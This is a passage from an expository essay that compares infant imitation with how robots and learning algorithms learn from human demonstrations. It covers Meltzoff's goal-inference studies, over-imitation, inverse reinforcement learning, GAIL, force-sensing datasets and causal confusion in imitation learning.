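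$$R=p\,R_{\text{image}}+(1-p)\,R_{\text{joint}}.$$

The training program picked a new random $p$ between 0 and 1 each time. The network had to use the blend to predict both the image and the joint angles at another moment in the action. When $p$ was close to 1, it had to predict the joint angles almost entirely from the image, and when $p$ was close to 0, it had to predict the image almost entirely from the joint angles. It could do both well only if the two codes were nearly interchangeable. By the end of training, the image and joint-angle codes for the same moment were almost identical.

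This is in one respect a better test than Kareer and colleagues' comparison. Their model always receives pictures of its own gripper when it acts, so its activity could be similar for people and robots because the pictures are similar. Recordings from monkeys that can see their own hands have the same weakness. Joint angles contain no visual information, so using them is equivalent to having the monkey act in the dark.

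Seker and colleagues then gave the network a single image of another robot arm acting from a different side of the table. Although it had trained only on its own arm, the network could use this image to generate a complete action for that arm. In some cases it reproduced the result (emulation), pushing the object in the direction the other arm had pushed it. But when the other arm pulled the object towards itself, the network copied the movement from its own point of view (imitation). It generated a pull towards its own base, which moved the object the opposite way. The network went back to emulation when the researchers removed everything except the other robot's hand from the image, and to imitation when they restored the robot's base.

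To find out whether joint angles mattered, Seker and colleagues trained ten networks on images and joint angles and ten on images alone, then tested each network on two scenes. The networks trained with joint angles copied the movement in all 20 tests, compared with 10 of 20 for those trained without them. The choice of scenes makes this comparison less conclusive, because the researchers had picked both after their full network copied the movement in them. The arm had also reached for the object from every direction during training, so a hand coming from the far side of the table wasn't entirely new to the networks.

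### Codes that stay apart

Other networks learn latent actions, which are their own codes for what changed between two video frames. According to *HARP-VLA* (2026), the codes from human and robot video are scattered and often poorly matched unless training explicitly aligns them.

*WLA$^3$* (2026) measures the mismatch with the kind of test that neuroscientists use on recorded cells. It trained a simple classifier to tell 12 actions apart from a model's codes for human video, then tested it on codes for robot video. With the paper's own model, the classifier was right 49% of the time on human video but only 22% on robot video. Guessing would give about 8%. With six other models, it scored between 10% and 16% on robot video. Pomper and colleagues' classifiers showed a similar drop between watching and acting, though the comparison isn't exact because both sets of the model's codes came from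 video rather than from performing actions.

Simple co-training, as in Kareer and colleagues' study, doesn't always work either. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, used a different pretrained model and a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. People demonstrated how to move objects that didn't appear in the robot's data. Without the human data, the robot scored 12.0 on a 100-point scale with partial credit. Adding the human data lowered the score to 8.0 when human and robot actions had separate formats, but raised it to 27.2 when they shared one. When people demonstrated opening and closing an air fryer, a task missing from the robot's data, both versions scored zero. One of them instead made the pick-and-place movement it had learned from robot data. Less varied pretraining might explain these failures, but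 Park and colleagues' results don't show whether it does.

Their own method compresses human and robot movements into one set of codes, and a term in the training loss pulls the average human code towards the average robot code. It scored 51.8 on the new objects and 62.7 on the air fryer. When they trained it without that term, the gap between human and robot codes grew from 1.53 to 3.81 and the scores fell to 43.3 and 49.7. So bringing the codes together helped, but the robot could still learn a good deal from people when the codes were further apart.

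### How the networks compare with the brain

The codes that networks share between seen and performed actions seem to represent the task or the type of action more than the movement. They resemble the human parietal code that Bougou and colleagues found, which distinguishes lifting from rotating, more than the monkey premotor activity that follows the speed and opening of a hand. Park and colleagues come nearest to a shared code for movement, because they also train their model to predict wrist and fingertip positions from images of either body. But researchers have mainly tested whether networks share codes for tasks and types of action. To test for a shared code for movement, they would have to keep the task the same and vary how people do it. For example, they could record people packing eggs with one hand or with two, and check whether the model distinguishes the two methods in the same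 way when its robot uses them.

We know more about which training produces a shared code in networks than in brains, because researchers can retrain a network on different data. Seker and colleagues' network needed only its own movements and the sight of them, which is also what the associative account says a baby needs to match hand movements. Kareer and colleagues' model needed varied robot data first. It then learned from human recordings that already gave hand positions in much the same format as the robot's actions, so the researchers had solved part of the correspondence problem for it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the researchers decided which seen and performed actions belonged together, and the closest equivalent for a baby is an adult who imitates her.

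It is much less clear whether copying depends on the shared code. In people, the evidence for a causal role in copying concerns whole brain areas, not the mirror neurons within them. In networks, Park's and Seker's teams showed that leaving something out of training makes copying worse. But the omission can change everything else the network learns, so it isn't the same as removing a shared code from a network that already has one.

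To test whether a network relies on its shared code, researchers would have to train it normally, silence the shared part of its activity and test it again, much as Guglielmi and colleagues silenced units in their model of the monkey brain. Kareer and colleagues' egg-packing robot would be a good candidate. If the shared code carries what the robot learned from people, silencing it should reduce sorting accuracy from 78% to around 57% but leave the robot able to pick up eggs as well as before. The experiments on robot policies described above compared networks with different training and did not include this test.

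There is even less evidence that mirror-like units would make an AI system empathetic. In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) found units in a tiny network that responded to either player's distress in a toy game. But the training data labelled helping as the correct move in some situations, and the circuit that relied almost entirely on these units produced a move that protected the network's own player.

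## Working out what the demonstrator was trying to do

Someone who can match a seen movement to one of their own still has to decide whether it is worth copying. If your friend cracks an egg with one hand while holding a phone in the other, you would probably aim for the same result but use both hands. If your friend puts the phone down and still uses one hand, you might suspect a reason for it. Mirror areas seem to contribute little to judgements about intentions, but very young children behave as if they take a demonstrator's purpose into account.

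### Finishing an act that failed

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested whether toddlers would copy what an adult did or what he was trying to do. It divided 40 children aged 18 months into four groups and used five objects that none of them had seen before, including a dumbbell that came apart and a cylinder that could hold a string of beads. One group saw the experimenter complete an act with each object. Another saw him try three times and fail without showing disappointment. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, for example, or the beads fell beside the cylinder. The third group saw him only handle the objects, and the fourth saw no demonstration.

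Each child then had 20 seconds with each object. Children who had seen only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five acts, about as many as those who had seen successes (3.8). The other two groups averaged 1.0 and 1.2. After seeing a failure, children took about five seconds to complete an act, so they can't have done much trial and error.

Nine of the ten children who only saw the experimenter handle the objects copied at least one arbitrary movement, such as sliding a loop along the edge of a screen. So toddlers of this age do copy movements with no apparent purpose.

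In a second experiment, 30 children saw a person's hand slip off the dumbbell and 30 saw mechanical pincers make the same movement. In the first group, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% in the second. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers interpret people, but not objects, in terms of goals and intentions. However, no group saw the machine succeed, so children may be less inclined to copy machines than people whether or not the machine succeeds.

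The first experiment doesn't have this problem, and it is good evidence that toddlers can work out an immediate goal they have never seen anyone achieve. It is weaker evidence that they think about the adult's state of mind, because a child could realise that the beads should end up in the cylinder without knowing why the man wanted them there.

### Turning on a lamp with the forehead

In an earlier experiment by Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a lamp by pressing it with his forehead. A week later, two thirds of them did the same, although their hands would have worked better. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested whether this depended on the adult having a choice. Thirteen infants saw the adult with her hands free on the table, and another 14 saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. Later, 69% of the infants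 who had seen free hands used their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands.

The researchers called this rational imitation. If the adult's hands were busy, that explains why she used her head, and infants whose hands are free don't need to copy her. If her hands were free, she must have had some other reason, so using the head may be worth trying. Every infant also pressed the lamp by hand, so those who used their heads were not just repeating the only method they knew.

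*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail a simpler explanation that Paulus and colleagues offered in 2011. An infant who leans forward usually puts both hands on the table for support, so infants may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are also on the table. To separate the two explanations, Paulus's team had an adult rest her hands on two balls on the table. This occupied her hands but kept them where infants put theirs for support, and infants copied her often. They copied less when her hands were free but in the air or hanging under a blanket. In a later study, the lamp's position let infants lean forward without support, and the difference in copying between free and occupied hands disappeared.

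Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the 2011 results have other explanations too. For example, the odd sight of a blanket around an adult may have distracted the infants. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first reproduced the original effect, with 71% of infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. They then let other infants get used to the blanket beforehand, and 73% of these infants copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied.

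Two of the original researchers have also given up their first explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely argue that no result could count against it, because it treated both copying and not copying as rational. They now think that infants treat the demonstration as a lesson. When an adult makes eye contact and calls the infant by name, the infant expects to learn how people are supposed to use the lamp. If the adult then turns it on with her head for no visible reason, that seems to the infant to be part of the lesson.

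They tested this with 69 infants. The original effect appeared when the adult addressed the infant, but not when the infant saw her do the same thing from across the room. Simple posture matching wouldn't predict that difference, or how loosely the infants copied. Of the 28 who used their heads, only three touched the lamp with their foreheads on the first attempt, while others used their mouths, noses or cheeks.

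Heimann and colleagues found no effect of covering the adult's hands. Among their 63 children, 46.2% copied the head touch when the adult's hands were visible and 45.9% when a blanket covered them. But the adult in this study never said or showed that she was cold, so the children may not have understood why her hands were covered.

Several groups, including some that reject the original explanation, have reproduced the effect with the original procedure, so it is probably real. But posture, distraction and teaching can each explain some of the results, which makes the experiment poor evidence that infants reason about why the adult used her head.

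### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children also copy steps that plainly achieve nothing, which researchers call over-imitation. Horner and Whiten first observed it in 2005. They showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then used it to pull the reward out through a hole in the front. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent, which made it obvious that the first step was useless.

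Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box directed a median of 59% of their pokes at the top hole. When they moved on to the transparent box, the median fell to 6%. The children directed 71% of their pokes at the top hole with the opaque box and 80% with the transparent one, even though the experimenter had told them to get the reward however they liked and had left the room.

The chimpanzees may have learned only where to poke, since poking sticks into holes comes naturally to them. But the contrast with children has held up. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review critical of many claims about human uniqueness, accepts that there is no evidence that apes copy steps they can see are irrelevant.

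Adults also copy unnecessary steps. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), 100 people saw someone open a puzzle box with unnecessary steps, and 84 of them then used at least some of these steps, compared with 18 of 121 people who tried the box without seeing a demonstration. Adults copied about as much as children. The participants didn't know they were in an experiment, so a wish to please the experimenter can't explain the copying.

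Researchers disagree about why children copy useless steps. Some think children might be confused about cause and effect, and assume that an adult's deliberate steps must do something. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* gives this some support, because children copied a useless step more often when the adult used the same tool for it as for the useful step. Others think children copy to be like the demonstrator, or because they take the steps to be a convention. In an experiment in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, an adult touched each bead to her forehead while making a necklace. Children copied this only if someone had told them that everyone there always did it.

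That result favours convention, at least for steps with no conceivable physical effect. Culture seems to matter as well. According to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, San and Aboriginal Australian children over-imitated as much as children in Brisbane, but Aka children in central Africa over-imitated much less than the children of neighbouring Ngandu farmers.

If a child copies the useless steps out of convention, they may understand the goal and also want to do the task properly. An engineer watching the same demonstration would probably call those steps noise, and a single recording isn't enough to tell which description is right.

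### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The algorithmic version of this problem is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and learns behaviour, whereas the inverse version starts from behaviour and infers a reward that would make it sensible. Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. If $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, then $R$ must satisfy

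$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi^*\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

for every other policy $\pi$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In words, no other way of behaving would have earned the demonstrator more.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because both sides are zero and every behaviour is equally good. If one reward passes, so does the same reward doubled. Rewards that describe different goals can also pass, and these are more troublesome. When your friend cracks an egg into a bowl, the same movements could be the best way to get the yolk into the bowl or to get an empty shell for a craft project. The difference matters only when something changes. If the bowl has a hole in it, someone who wants the yolk will look for another bowl, but someone who wants the shell may not bother.

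Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which departing from the demonstrator's actions loses the most, with a penalty for large rewards. This usually rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it is a rule of thumb, and there is no particular reason to expect it to find what the person wanted.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes instead that people usually but not always choose what is best for them. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a whole course of action $\tau$ is

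$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward and the sum covers all the alternatives. The algorithm looks for the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. The name comes from the fact that this formula gives the most random behaviour that still matches the demonstrator's on average, in whichever features the engineer chose to measure.

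Suppose your friend cracks ten eggs, eight on the rim of the bowl, one on the counter and one with a knife. The best-fitting reward makes the rim worth $\ln 8\approx 2.1$ more than either alternative, which gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A reward of zero would give each method a probability of one third, and would make these ten choices about 99 times less likely. So we can reject a reward of zero whenever behaviour isn't random. But if the rim was always closest, we still can't tell whether your friend prefers rims or just uses whatever is closest.

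### The head touch as a calculation

The same approach can show what the rational reading of the head-touch experiment requires. Suppose an infant considers two goals. The adult may just want the lamp on, or she may want to turn it on with her head. The infant begins by giving the second goal a probability of only 0.1, since people rarely want such a thing. The other numbers, also invented, are the chances that she would use her head:

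| | Hands free | Hands holding a blanket |
|---|---|---|
| If she just wants the lamp on | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| If she wants to use her head | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the head goal after seeing the head touch | 0.83 | 0.14 |

With free hands, for example, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.02\times 0.9}\approx 0.83 .$$

The infant sees the same movement in both conditions and reaches opposite conclusions. Almost all of the difference comes from the 0.02, which represents the knowledge that people with free hands hardly ever press things with their heads. In the maximum-entropy formula, it means that using the head is worth about 3.9 less than using a hand. An infant who thought heads and hands were equally convenient would use 0.5 instead and end up at 0.17 with free hands and 0.14 with occupied ones, which would give little reason to treat the two demonstrations differently.

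The calculation also shows why this explanation is hard to test: we could adjust the numbers to fit almost any result, unless someone separately measures what infants believe about blankets. In Heimann's study, for example, infants who saw no reason for the blanket might have assumed that the adult could easily have taken her hands out. The 0.6 would then drop to 0.02 as well, and the calculation would predict the same result in both conditions, which is what the study found.

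### Matching the demonstrator without naming a goal

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids choosing a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. It trains two networks against each other. One is the policy, which practises the task. The other, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. The policy earns more reward the more its behaviour looks like the demonstrator's to the discriminator. In one common form,

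$$r(s,a)=-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose that pressing the lamp by hand makes up 8% of the demonstrator's recorded steps but only 2% of the policy's. The best possible discriminator then outputs $8/(8+2)=0.8$, and the policy receives a reward of 1.6 for pressing the lamp. The reward falls as the policy does this more often. Once the policy and the demonstrator behave identically, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action, which gives a reward of 0.69.

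GAIL has an advantage over behaviour cloning because its training includes the results of the policy's own mistakes, and the policy gets more reward for returning to states the demonstrator visited. But when training succeeds, the discriminator scores all actions equally, so it provides no goal for new situations. GAIL also needs recorded actions, though a 2018 variant by Torabi and colleagues compares changes of state instead and can use video.

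In their basic form, none of these methods would do what Meltzoff's toddlers did. Given the failed attempts, GAIL would reward a policy for dropping the beads beside the cylinder, because that is what the demonstrator did. If one of the features in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is whether the beads end up in the cylinder, the algorithm would learn a reward that discourages putting them there, because the demonstrator's average for that feature is zero.

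To get the right answer, an algorithm would need to allow for people failing to do what they intend. When Meltzoff's experimenter tried to press a button with a stick, he missed first to the left, then to the right, then too high. Someone aiming at the button with an unsteady hand might well miss in different directions, but someone who wanted to tap the box beside it would have no reason to keep changing the spot. The pattern of misses is therefore a clue to the goal, but only for a learner that already expects people to aim at things and sometimes miss.

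### What robots now learn from human video

Some recent robot systems separate what should happen from how to make it happen. In *LUCID*, Gupta, Shi and Yuan (2026) trained an "intent model" on 20,000 clips of people, mostly from YouTube, for each of three tasks: stirring, wiping a surface and putting objects in a bin. The model uses recent camera images to predict how the object and the palm of the hand will move over the next second. A separate controller, trained by trial and error in simulation, works out the joint movements that will produce this motion. The model then makes a new prediction, and the robot continues.

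The robot succeeded in 73% of trials on these tasks, in settings that the intent model had not been trained on. The researchers also trained intent models for two other tasks, pushing a block into position and threading a cable through fixtures, using an hour of smartphone video for each. A robot hand and a two-jawed gripper, each with its own controller, both succeeded in 19 of 30 trials using the same predictions. This is close to emulation, since the main target is the object's motion, which the hand and gripper each produce in their own way.

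"Intent" here means much less than it does in psychology. The model predicts what usually happens next and doesn't represent what the person wanted. As a result, it can't detect when a task is finished, and someone has to stop the robot stirring. Because it is trained to predict whatever happened next in the clip, video of someone missing a cylinder would teach it to predict a miss.

Even so, predicting what people usually do can look like understanding what they want. After the robot wiped up ketchup with a tissue, the researchers put a bin nearby, and the robot threw the tissue away. Nobody had trained this model on the binning task. Gupta and colleagues think some of the people in the wiping clips happened to throw their tissues away.

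Fedozzi, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Neural Processes for Self-Supervised Goal Discovery in Action Imitation*, asked whether information about goals can emerge in a network not trained to find them. They trained Seker and colleagues' predictive network, and variants of it, on the same simulated arm recordings. They then froze each network and trained a classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether the arm would grasp an object or move it.

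With the original design, the classifier did well only if the network had seen the end of the action, when the object's position reveals the goal. Adding an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh some observations more heavily than others, made the goal detectable from the beginning of the action. A network trained only to reproduce its input, not to predict, did no better than chance. So predicting the rest of an action can lead a network to encode the action's goal. But there were only two "goals", both types of action, and the network watched a simulated arm, not a person. The classifier also needed labelled examples.

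### What children already know

Meltzoff's toddlers needed to watch only about 20 seconds of failed attempts per object. LUCID's intent model did badly on the binning task with 1,000 or 2,000 clips; the robot often reached the object but couldn't identify the bin. The comparison overstates how quickly the toddlers learned, because they had already spent 18 months handling objects and watching people, but it does show how much that experience helped them infer the goal.

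Infants get some of that knowledge from their own movements. In *Infant action understanding* (2024), infants who had practised using a cane to reach a toy later copied the goal of an adult who used one. Among infants who had not practised, copying the goal depended on how skilled they already were at this kind of action. The trained infants did not pay more attention to the demonstration, so practice seems to have changed how they interpreted it. This kind of experience could supply the 0.02 in the head-touch calculation, because an infant who has pressed many things knows that using a hand is easier than using the head.

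An algorithm needs a source for such assumptions. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers provide many of them when they choose the possible rewards, the features to measure and the penalty for each movement. In LUCID, the clips show what people do with spoons and tissues, while the controller learns in simulation what its own body can do.

But explicit assumptions about goals may not always be necessary. Leibo, Köster and colleagues argue in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* (2022) that, in the right environment, trial-and-error learning alone could produce faithful copying of both useful techniques and rituals. If so, some of children's imitation may not require reasoning about the demonstrator.

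Large pretrained models are another source, because their training data contain many examples of people pursuing ordinary goals. Gupta and colleagues recently tested this with Veo 3.1, a general video generator. They gave it a picture of the scene, had it generate a video of the task, and used the motion in that video to guide the same controller. The robot succeeded in 28% of trials. The generated videos contained mistakes, such as a surface becoming clean where nobody had wiped it.

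The gap between 28% and 73% overstates how much less Veo had learned about the tasks. Veo made one video at the start of each trial, whereas the intent model made new predictions throughout. When a failed grasp knocked the spoon away during stirring, the rest of Veo's plan depended on a spoon that was no longer there. A fairer test would let Veo produce a new video whenever the scene changed, but generating video still takes a lot of computation, so systems of this kind usually plan only once.

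## What a demonstration does not record

People who watch a demonstration already know much about objects, bodies and ordinary goals. A model has to get that knowledge from its training data, which leave a lot out. Ordinary video shows the demonstrator's movements but not the commands that produced them, and even a complete log of actions doesn't include the demonstrator's reasons.

### The same cup, full or empty

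Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCOIN*, describe this gap with a formula. Let $o$ be what the camera shows, $a$ the action, and $z$ the demonstrator's hidden state at that moment, such as what they are about to reach for and how heavy they expect it to be. For a list of possible states, their formula becomes

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_z p(z\mid o)\,p(a\mid o,z).$$

The probability of an action given an observation is the action's average probability across all the states the demonstrator might be in, weighted by how likely each state is. A policy trained on pairs of observations and actions learns only this average.

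Suppose an operator drives a robot to pick up paper coffee cups with lids. She filled half of them herself and remembers which, but the camera can't see inside. The robot's log records her grip force exactly. With the friction from the earlier egg example and some invented weights, the forces are:

| | Empty cup | Full cup |
|---|---|---|
| Grip that works | 0.1 to 2 newtons | 3.5 newtons or more |
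| Operator's grip | 1 newton | 5 newtons |
| Grip of a policy that minimises squared error | 3 newtons | 3 newtons |

The policy crushes the empty cups and drops the full ones. A policy that outputs probabilities would do better by choosing 1 newton half the time and 5 newtons the other half, but it would still use the wrong force on about half the cups. More demonstrations wouldn't help either policy. The video in the egg example left out the force, whereas this log records every force but not the operator's reason for choosing it.

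### Touch and force

Force is still the most obvious thing missing from human video, and there is now good evidence about how much it matters. For *FACT*, Cao, Hong and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people wear pressure-sensing gloves and cameras on the head and both wrists. Their dataset, EgoForce, contains about 2,000 hours of video, hand movements and forces from 1,000 tasks. To make readings from different gloves comparable, the researchers pressed an inflatable bladder against the sensors at known pressures and converted each sensor's readings into force. More than two thirds of the data involve fine work, such as folding, threading and assembling.

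FACT is the model they trained on these recordings and 100 hours of teleoperated robot data. It predicts the robot's next movements together with the forces its fingertips will feel. They then trained it further on each of ten tasks, with 10 robot demonstrations and 90 human ones per task. To find out what the glove readings contributed, they also pretrained one version without the human forces and another without any human data. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials for the seven tasks with a clear pass or fail:

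| Task | Human data with force | Human data without force | Robot data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a laboratory pipette | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Opening a test-tube cap | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Opening a small flip cap | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Tying shoelaces | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffling cards | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Grasping several objects | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Using a screwdriver | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 70) | 29 | 9 | 5 |

The force readings also helped on the other three tasks: playing a harp, playing a xylophone and setting the volume on a pipette. With ten trials per task, most of the individual differences could be luck, but luck doesn't easily explain the test-tube result or the totals. All the versions ran on the same robot hands, with force sensors in their fingertips, so the gain came from what the demonstrators' gloves had recorded.

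Cao and colleagues also measured prediction error on held-out data as they increased the amount of human data. Force readings lowered the error by 10 to 14% at every dataset size. Going by their percentages, 1,000 hours of data with force readings gave slightly lower error than 2,000 hours without them.

Gloves can change the demonstration. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TacClip* that a layer of material over the fingertip can dull the wearer's sense of touch or alter the friction. Someone feeling for the end of a roll of clear tape relies on the sensations that a glove can dull. Their alternative is a small plastic clip that leaves the pad of the finger bare and measures how the fingertip bulges when it presses on something. Its force estimates are typically off by less than 0.5 newtons, which is accurate enough to distinguish the two grips on the coffee cup. However, it estimates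 only the total force on the fingertip, not how much of it presses straight in and how much pulls sideways.

### Attention, effort and preparation

Wu and colleagues tried to record more of the hidden state itself. They point out that when you lift a cup, your eyes reach the rim before your hand sets off. Your forearm muscles tighten to suit the weight you expect before the cup leaves the table, and electrical activity in your brain starts to build up hundreds of milliseconds before you move. Their dataset contains 12,500 hours of egocentric video in three tiers, each with an additional kind of signal:

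| Tier | Hours | Muscle activity | Brain activity at the scalp | Where the wearer was looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10,000 | No | No | Inferred from video |
| Exertion | 2,000 | Yes | No | Inferred from video |
| Cognition, everyday settings | about 150 | Yes | Yes | Inferred from video |
| Cognition, at a desk | about 350 | Yes | Yes | Measured with an eye tracker |

The dataset contains measured gaze for less than 3% of its hours. For the rest, software estimates the wearer's gaze from two seconds of video at a time. These estimates could be a useful training signal, but they aren't new evidence about the wearer, because they come from the same video the model already has. The muscle recordings do add information that no camera captured, but they don't include grip force. Researchers would have to infer it from the muscle activity, and the team weighed the objects in the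 second and third tiers to make that easier.

The desk sessions also separate planning from doing, because movement easily swamps the faint signals from the scalp. The participant sits still and imagines the task when the screen turns blue, then carries it out when the screen turns green.

Wu and colleagues did not train a policy on these recordings, so nobody knows yet whether doing so would make robots better. They say that their premise is untested and that the hidden state may add nothing to what the video already shows.

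There is also a difficulty with using such signals once a robot is working by itself, because it has no demonstrator whose muscles it could measure. Wu and colleagues suggest training one model to predict the signals, $m$, from the observation, and another to choose actions from both. But if both models are perfect, combining them gives

$$\sum_m p(m\mid o)\,p(a\mid o,m)=p(a\mid o),$$

which is the same average as before. The predicted muscle activity can't tell the robot whether the cup is full, because the prediction comes from a picture of a closed cup. The extra signals might still help a model learn faster from limited data, or show it which parts of the picture to use.

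### Which cue the demonstrator used

A recording can contain everything the demonstrator relied on without showing which parts those were. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every demonstration but fails when somebody moves the bowl.

Researchers call this causal confusion, and it is worse when the misleading cue results from the demonstrator's own action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose a recording has 200 moments and the driver brakes from moment 101 to moment 120. If the light lags by one moment, a policy that brakes whenever the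 light is on disagrees with the driver only at moments 101 and 121, so it gets 99% of the actions right. On the road, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

The policy drives better when the dashboard is covered, so in this case more information makes it worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Atari games by displaying the previous action as a small number on the screen. In Pong, a policy given the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately than one without it, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which a policy that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions.

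This makes causal confusion hard to detect, because researchers usually test a cloned policy by how well it predicts held-out demonstrations. Causal confusion also differs somewhat from the build-up of small errors, since a policy that relies on the brake light can fail at the first pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues propose solving this by experiment. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it learns a policy for each possible set of causes. They then find the situations in which these policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. If no expert is available, they run the policies and see which earns the most reward. In the car example, switching the light on by hand and seeing that the driver doesn't react would be enough. Their method asked the expert far fewer questions than DAgger did, since the expert only has to settle which inputs matter.

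Gaze is another clue, since a driver who brakes for a pedestrian has usually looked at the pedestrian. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to steer a policy towards the relevant parts of the image. Adding gaze this way improved an earlier method that hides whole objects at random. This is some evidence that recordings of attention can help a policy, although it doesn't come from HumanCOIN. The policy needs the gaze only while it is learning, so this approach also avoids the difficulty with working alone.

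### Knowledge the learner cannot see

Covering the dashboard doesn't help when the recording lacks information the expert needed. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider driving data that drones filmed from above. The footage shows each car's position and speed but not the tail lights, which the drivers could see.

In the simplified version, a driver should accelerate only if two yes-or-no facts match. The drone records one of them but not the other, which is the tail light of the car in front. The driver sees both, always chooses correctly and scores 1. From above, the driver seems to accelerate at random half the time, whatever the visible fact is. A perfect clone therefore also accelerates at random, and scores 0.5. The clone has copied its data correctly, and the problem is the same as with the coffee cup.

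Zhang and colleagues also worked out when hidden information does no harm. Their test uses a diagram of what influences what. A learner can be sure of matching the expert only if its observations account for every link between the expert's choice and the result, other than the effects of the choice itself. If the tail light affected the driver's behaviour but had no bearing on how well the drive went, cloning from drone footage would work. The coffee cup example fails the test because the cup's contents affect both the operator's grip and whether that grip holds. Much of what goes on in a demonstrator's head presumably passes the test, so a robot may not need all of it.

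This approach has become more practical. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses causal diagrams to decide which observations a policy should rely on. In long simulated tasks with hidden influences, standard imitation methods learned nothing useful. The paper's methods did far better than earlier causal methods and sometimes outperformed the expert. Someone still has to supply the diagram, which is much easier for a simulated task than for one in a real kitchen.

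Some influences are hidden from the expert as well, such as a gust of wind that disturbs both a drone and its pilot's commands. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish these from influences the expert can see, because a learner should ignore the hidden noise instead of copying its effects. Their method uses the earlier part of each recording to separate the two.

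### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A model that has learned from well-informed people can make a further mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, so the expert always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had heard.

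A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. If the model then makes the choice itself and picks box 1 at random, it predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize, as if the expert, who knew where the prize was, had chosen it. The true probability is one half, because the model chose at random.

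Something similar could happen with the coffee cups if a policy with a memory picks a light grip by chance. In the demonstrations, the operator used a light grip only on empty cups, so the policy would lift the cup quickly, as the operator did with empty ones.

Ortega and colleagues apply this to language models. If a model with no menu in front of it writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may take its own sentence as evidence that they are. People who write such sentences have usually seen the menu. The correct calculation treats the model's own action as something it has done to the world, which tells it nothing about what was already true:

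$$P(\text{prize in box 1}\mid \text{expert opens box 1})=1,\qquad P(\text{prize in box 1}\mid do(\text{open box 1}))=\tfrac12 .$$

Here $do$ marks an action that the model chose itself. The observations that follow are still evidence, so a model that finds the frog should update its beliefs as usual. The problem also disappears if the observations reveal what the expert knew, as they often do.

Ortega and colleagues point to a parallel in the brain. When the motor system sends a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system so the brain doesn't mistake its own movements for events in the outside world. Researchers have suggested that this is why you can't tickle yourself.

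### The thinking behind a text

Written text is a demonstration too, and it leaves out most of the thinking that produced it. A textbook may present a proof in four lines without mentioning the failed attempts or the background that makes each line obvious. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model learns better if the missing thoughts are filled in.

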